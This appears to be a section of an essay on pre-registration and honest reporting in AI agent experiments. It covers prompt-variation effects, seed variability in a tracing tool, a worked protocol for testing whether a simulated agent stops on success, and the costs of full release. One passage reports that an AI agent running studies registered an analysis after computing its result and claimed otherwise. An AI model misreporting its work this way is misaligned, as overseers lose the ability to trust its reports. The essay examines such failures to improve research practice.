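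Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, proposes a similar template for experiments on language models. It also asks researchers to disclose their pilot tests, including how many prompts they tried. To show why this matters, she ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency for an estimate to move towards a number mentioned beforehand. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring like that of humans, no anchoring, or the reverse. A researcher could even have reported consistent anchoring in three models by leaving out the versions that showed something else.

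*Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026), which includes experiments with agents that play the video game Doom, gives an example of fixed thresholds. Before running one comparison, the researchers set numerical conditions for failure and strong success, and classed every other outcome as a partial success. They designed the experiments with one set of seeds and ran the final evaluation with another. They also published a hash of the plan, which is a short code calculated from its text. Changing even one character of the text changes the code.

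*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, October 2026) gives a good example of a criterion that a result failed to meet. It introduces BehaviorTrace, a set of tools for checking whether a method can trace a model's behaviour back to the rollouts that taught it. Nautiyal trained a small language model to answer the made-up word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". He then calculated how training on each of a set of new responses would change the network, and checked whether that change pointed towards producing "QZXBT". If the method worked, it should score responses containing "QZXBT" higher than other responses to the same prompt.

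A simpler control ranked the responses by the size of the change, ignoring its direction. To meet the pre-registered criterion, the method had to do clearly better than both chance and this control, with a 95 per cent interval no wider than 0.15. In the table, 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

| Seed | Method being tested | Control using size alone | Test prompts that produced "QZXBT" |
|---|---|---|---|
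| 0 | 0.486 | 0.726 | 20 of 20 |
| 1 | 0.624 | 0.524 | 8 of 20 |
| 2 | 0.629 | 0.737 | 14 of 20 |

None of the three seeds met the criterion. Seed 1 came very close, because the method beat both chance and the control, but its interval was too wide at 0.152. Without a limit set in advance, this could easily have been called a success. When Nautiyal generated a new set of responses from the same checkpoint, the score fell to 0.526 and its interval included chance. The strength of the behaviour also differed greatly between seeds, despite identical training settings.

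All three seeds met another pre-registered criterion, for individual words instead of whole responses. BehaviorTrace tests a way of tracing behaviour in one small model, not whether an agent has foresight. But a team that had run only seed 1 and relaxed the limit slightly could have published the opposite conclusion about whole responses.

Pre-registration is still unusual in artificial intelligence. *Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) described it as increasingly common in medicine and psychology but rarely discussed by language-processing researchers. By then, major machine-learning conferences had held several workshops for pre-registered papers only, according to *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021). *Reproducibility* (2025), a paper on AI governance, noted that the field's publication venues did not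 require pre-registration. In 2026, *Evaluation Cards* included a public, dated plan in its checklist for reporting AI evaluations, and a few studies of agents, including the Doom experiments, used one.

Registration doesn't guarantee that the plan came before the result. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), whose studies were run by an AI agent, discloses that one analysis was registered a day after its result had been computed, in a document that claimed the registration came first. The document has since been withdrawn. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) discloses that the researchers chose which of two sets of results to treat as primary after they knew both, so readers can treat that choice as exploratory.

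### A protocol for "experiments, then stops on success"

These rules would suit the claim that DeepMind's XLand agents experiment until they recognise success. Suppose a team has a similar simulated agent that must put a black, a purple and a yellow cube in a row, with the purple one in the middle. The room also contains two spheres that are irrelevant to the goal.

**Write the definition.** The team trains two agents and watches 200 of their episodes, looking for the behaviour. It can choose striking episodes at this stage, because none of them will count. Its first draft might wrongly treat an agent stuck in a corner as having stopped, and the team would then correct it. The final definition could require all of the following:

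1. The agent makes at least three different arrangements of the cubes that don't satisfy the goal, and moves the cubes more often than the spheres.
2. It then makes an arrangement that does satisfy the goal.
3. It leaves the cubes alone for the next ten seconds, while it is still free to reach them.

Before the evaluation, the team publishes the definition, the program that applies it, and the evaluation plan, which uses five new seeds, the final checkpoint of each, and 200 episodes per seed. It also sets two thresholds. The training method will count as reliably producing the pattern if the lower 95 per cent limit is above 10 per cent in at least four of the five agents. An individual agent will count as responding to success if it leaves the cubes alone at least 50 percentage points more often when its goal is met than when it isn't.

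The program labels every new episode. To check its labels, two people score a random 100 of these episodes without knowing the seed, the goal or the program's label.

To test whether an agent stops because it has succeeded, the team makes two copies of the simulation whenever the agent has met the first two conditions. In the first copy, the team keeps the goal but swaps the two halves of its description. In the second, the team changes the goal so that the yellow cube should be in the middle. If the agent stopped because it had succeeded, it should leave the cubes alone in the first copy and start moving them again in the second. Rewording the goal checks that the agent isn't just reacting to new text.

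The team should compare the copies with each other, not with the original episode. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, restored copies matched one another in all 24 situations tested, but differed from the original run in 9 to 24 of them, depending on the setup. The copies and the original used different parts of the sequence of random numbers.

**Report each seed.** The results might look like this (all the numbers are invented):

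| Seed | Episodes with the pattern, out of 200 | 95% interval for the rate | Leaves cubes alone, same goal | Leaves cubes alone, changed goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 25–38% | 89% | 13% |
| 2 | 48 | 19–30% | 86% | 84% |
| 3 | 55 | 22–34% | 91% | 17% |
| 4 | 0 | 0–2% | Too few cases | Too few cases |
| 5 | 3 | 0.5–4% | Too few cases | Too few cases |

The pooled rate is 16.8 per cent, but none of the five agents is close to that. Only three pass the 10 per cent limit, so the team can't say the method reliably produces the pattern. With three out of five, the share of training runs that would produce it could be anywhere from 15 to 95 per cent.

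The stopping test is needed to tell agent 2 from agents 1 and 3, because their videos would look just the same. Agent 2 leaves the cubes alone whether or not they satisfy the goal, perhaps because it stops at any neat row. The team could accurately write that two of the five agents (1 and 3) often rearranged the cubes until the cubes met the goal and then stopped, and that changing the goal made these agents start again. To call the rearranging an "experiment", the team would also have to test whether each attempt depended on the result of the last.

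**The team should choose its clips at random.** It shows five episodes drawn from the 168 that contain the pattern, labelled as drawn from that group, and five drawn from all 1,000. It needs both sets because there is a 40 per cent chance that none of the five drawn from all 1,000 will contain the pattern. A team could repeat a private draw until it liked the clips, so the plan should name a source of random numbers that nobody on the team controls, such as a national lottery draw on a given date.

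### Costs and objections

Training five agents takes more computing than any other part of this protocol. Evaluation takes little. At XLand's speed, 1,000 two-minute episodes come to 900,000 steps, less than a thousandth of one per cent of the steps DeepMind used to train its final generation. Training even a fairly small language model can take a lot of computing. Training the first agent studied by Raoof and colleagues, which had 8 billion parameters, occupied 24 graphics processors for about 46 hours, or roughly 1,100 processor-hours, so five seeds would take about 5,500.

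A precise comparison of two training methods may therefore be impractical. Behaviours can vary between seeds even more than test scores do. In BehaviorTrace, the standard deviation between seeds was 30 percentage points, though this is a rough estimate from three seeds. With that much variation, the formula from *What Broke & Why* gives 36 seeds per method to detect a difference of 20 points.

A team that can do only one full-size training run can still count episodes, as long as it says that its claim applies only to that agent. It can also train smaller agents on several seeds to find out whether a behaviour is likely to vary, although smaller agents may behave differently.

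Tests on real robots also require human labor, because someone has to reset the scene after each attempt. ArmnetBench estimates that resetting and scoring took about 10 seconds per rollout, or seven hours for the whole benchmark, although an operator also had to watch the robots during rollouts. The equipment for each single-arm station cost about $359. When rollouts take a lot of time or money, a team can use a sequential test, such as the one in *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), which lets it stop once it has enough evidence to distinguish two policies. The team has to fix the stopping rule in advance, or it could stop when the results looked good.

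Storage need not prevent full release, at least for text and simulations. If DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million training responses averaged 30,000 characters each, they would take up about 160 gigabytes, which fits on many laptops. If a simulator always behaves identically given the same seed and actions, a team can publish the seed and actions instead of video. A snapshot of the simulation alone may not be enough, as the experiment with restored copies showed. Video of physical robots takes more space, but Selvaraj and colleagues published about 26 hours of it from three cameras.

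Companies have good reasons to keep some records secret, since rollouts may contain private data or dangerous instructions, and competitors could train their own models on them. A company can still publish the definition, the counts for each seed and a random sample of rollouts that it has checked for sensitive material. It can also publish hashes of the full logs and let an outside auditor run the detector on the logs themselves. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026), a study of reinforcement-learning agents, links each main result to the size and hash of the file that produced it. A hash shows that nobody has changed a file since the hash was published, but not that the company logged every episode.

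A fixed definition can miss behavior that nobody expected. OpenAI's researchers did not expect their hide-and-seek agents to surf on boxes, so they could not have pre-registered a definition of it. Vaccaro replies that pre-registration allows exploration as long as researchers label it. A team that discovers box surfing by accident can show the clip as a discovery, write a definition, and count surfing in new episodes. Full release also lets other people apply their own definitions to the old recordings.

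Vaccaro argues that pre-registration is more useful when an experiment is cheap to repeat, because a researcher can try hundreds of versions without anyone knowing. She quotes Horton and colleagues, who find it hard to see the benefit when a run costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Others can rerun the published version, but they can't see the abandoned ones. Even with pre-registration, a dishonest team could try many versions first and register afterwards. Asking for a history of pilot tests wouldn't prevent this, but the team would have to lie in writing, and full logs might later expose the lie.

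One case is enough to show that something can happen. A single uncut video of the robot hand turning the cube in a rubber glove proves that it can do so, and no success rate is needed. The video must show the whole attempt, and the team must disclose any help from people or other programs. Saying in the caption that the hand "copes with" gloves is a claim about reliability, so viewers would also need to know how many times the hand dropped the cube.
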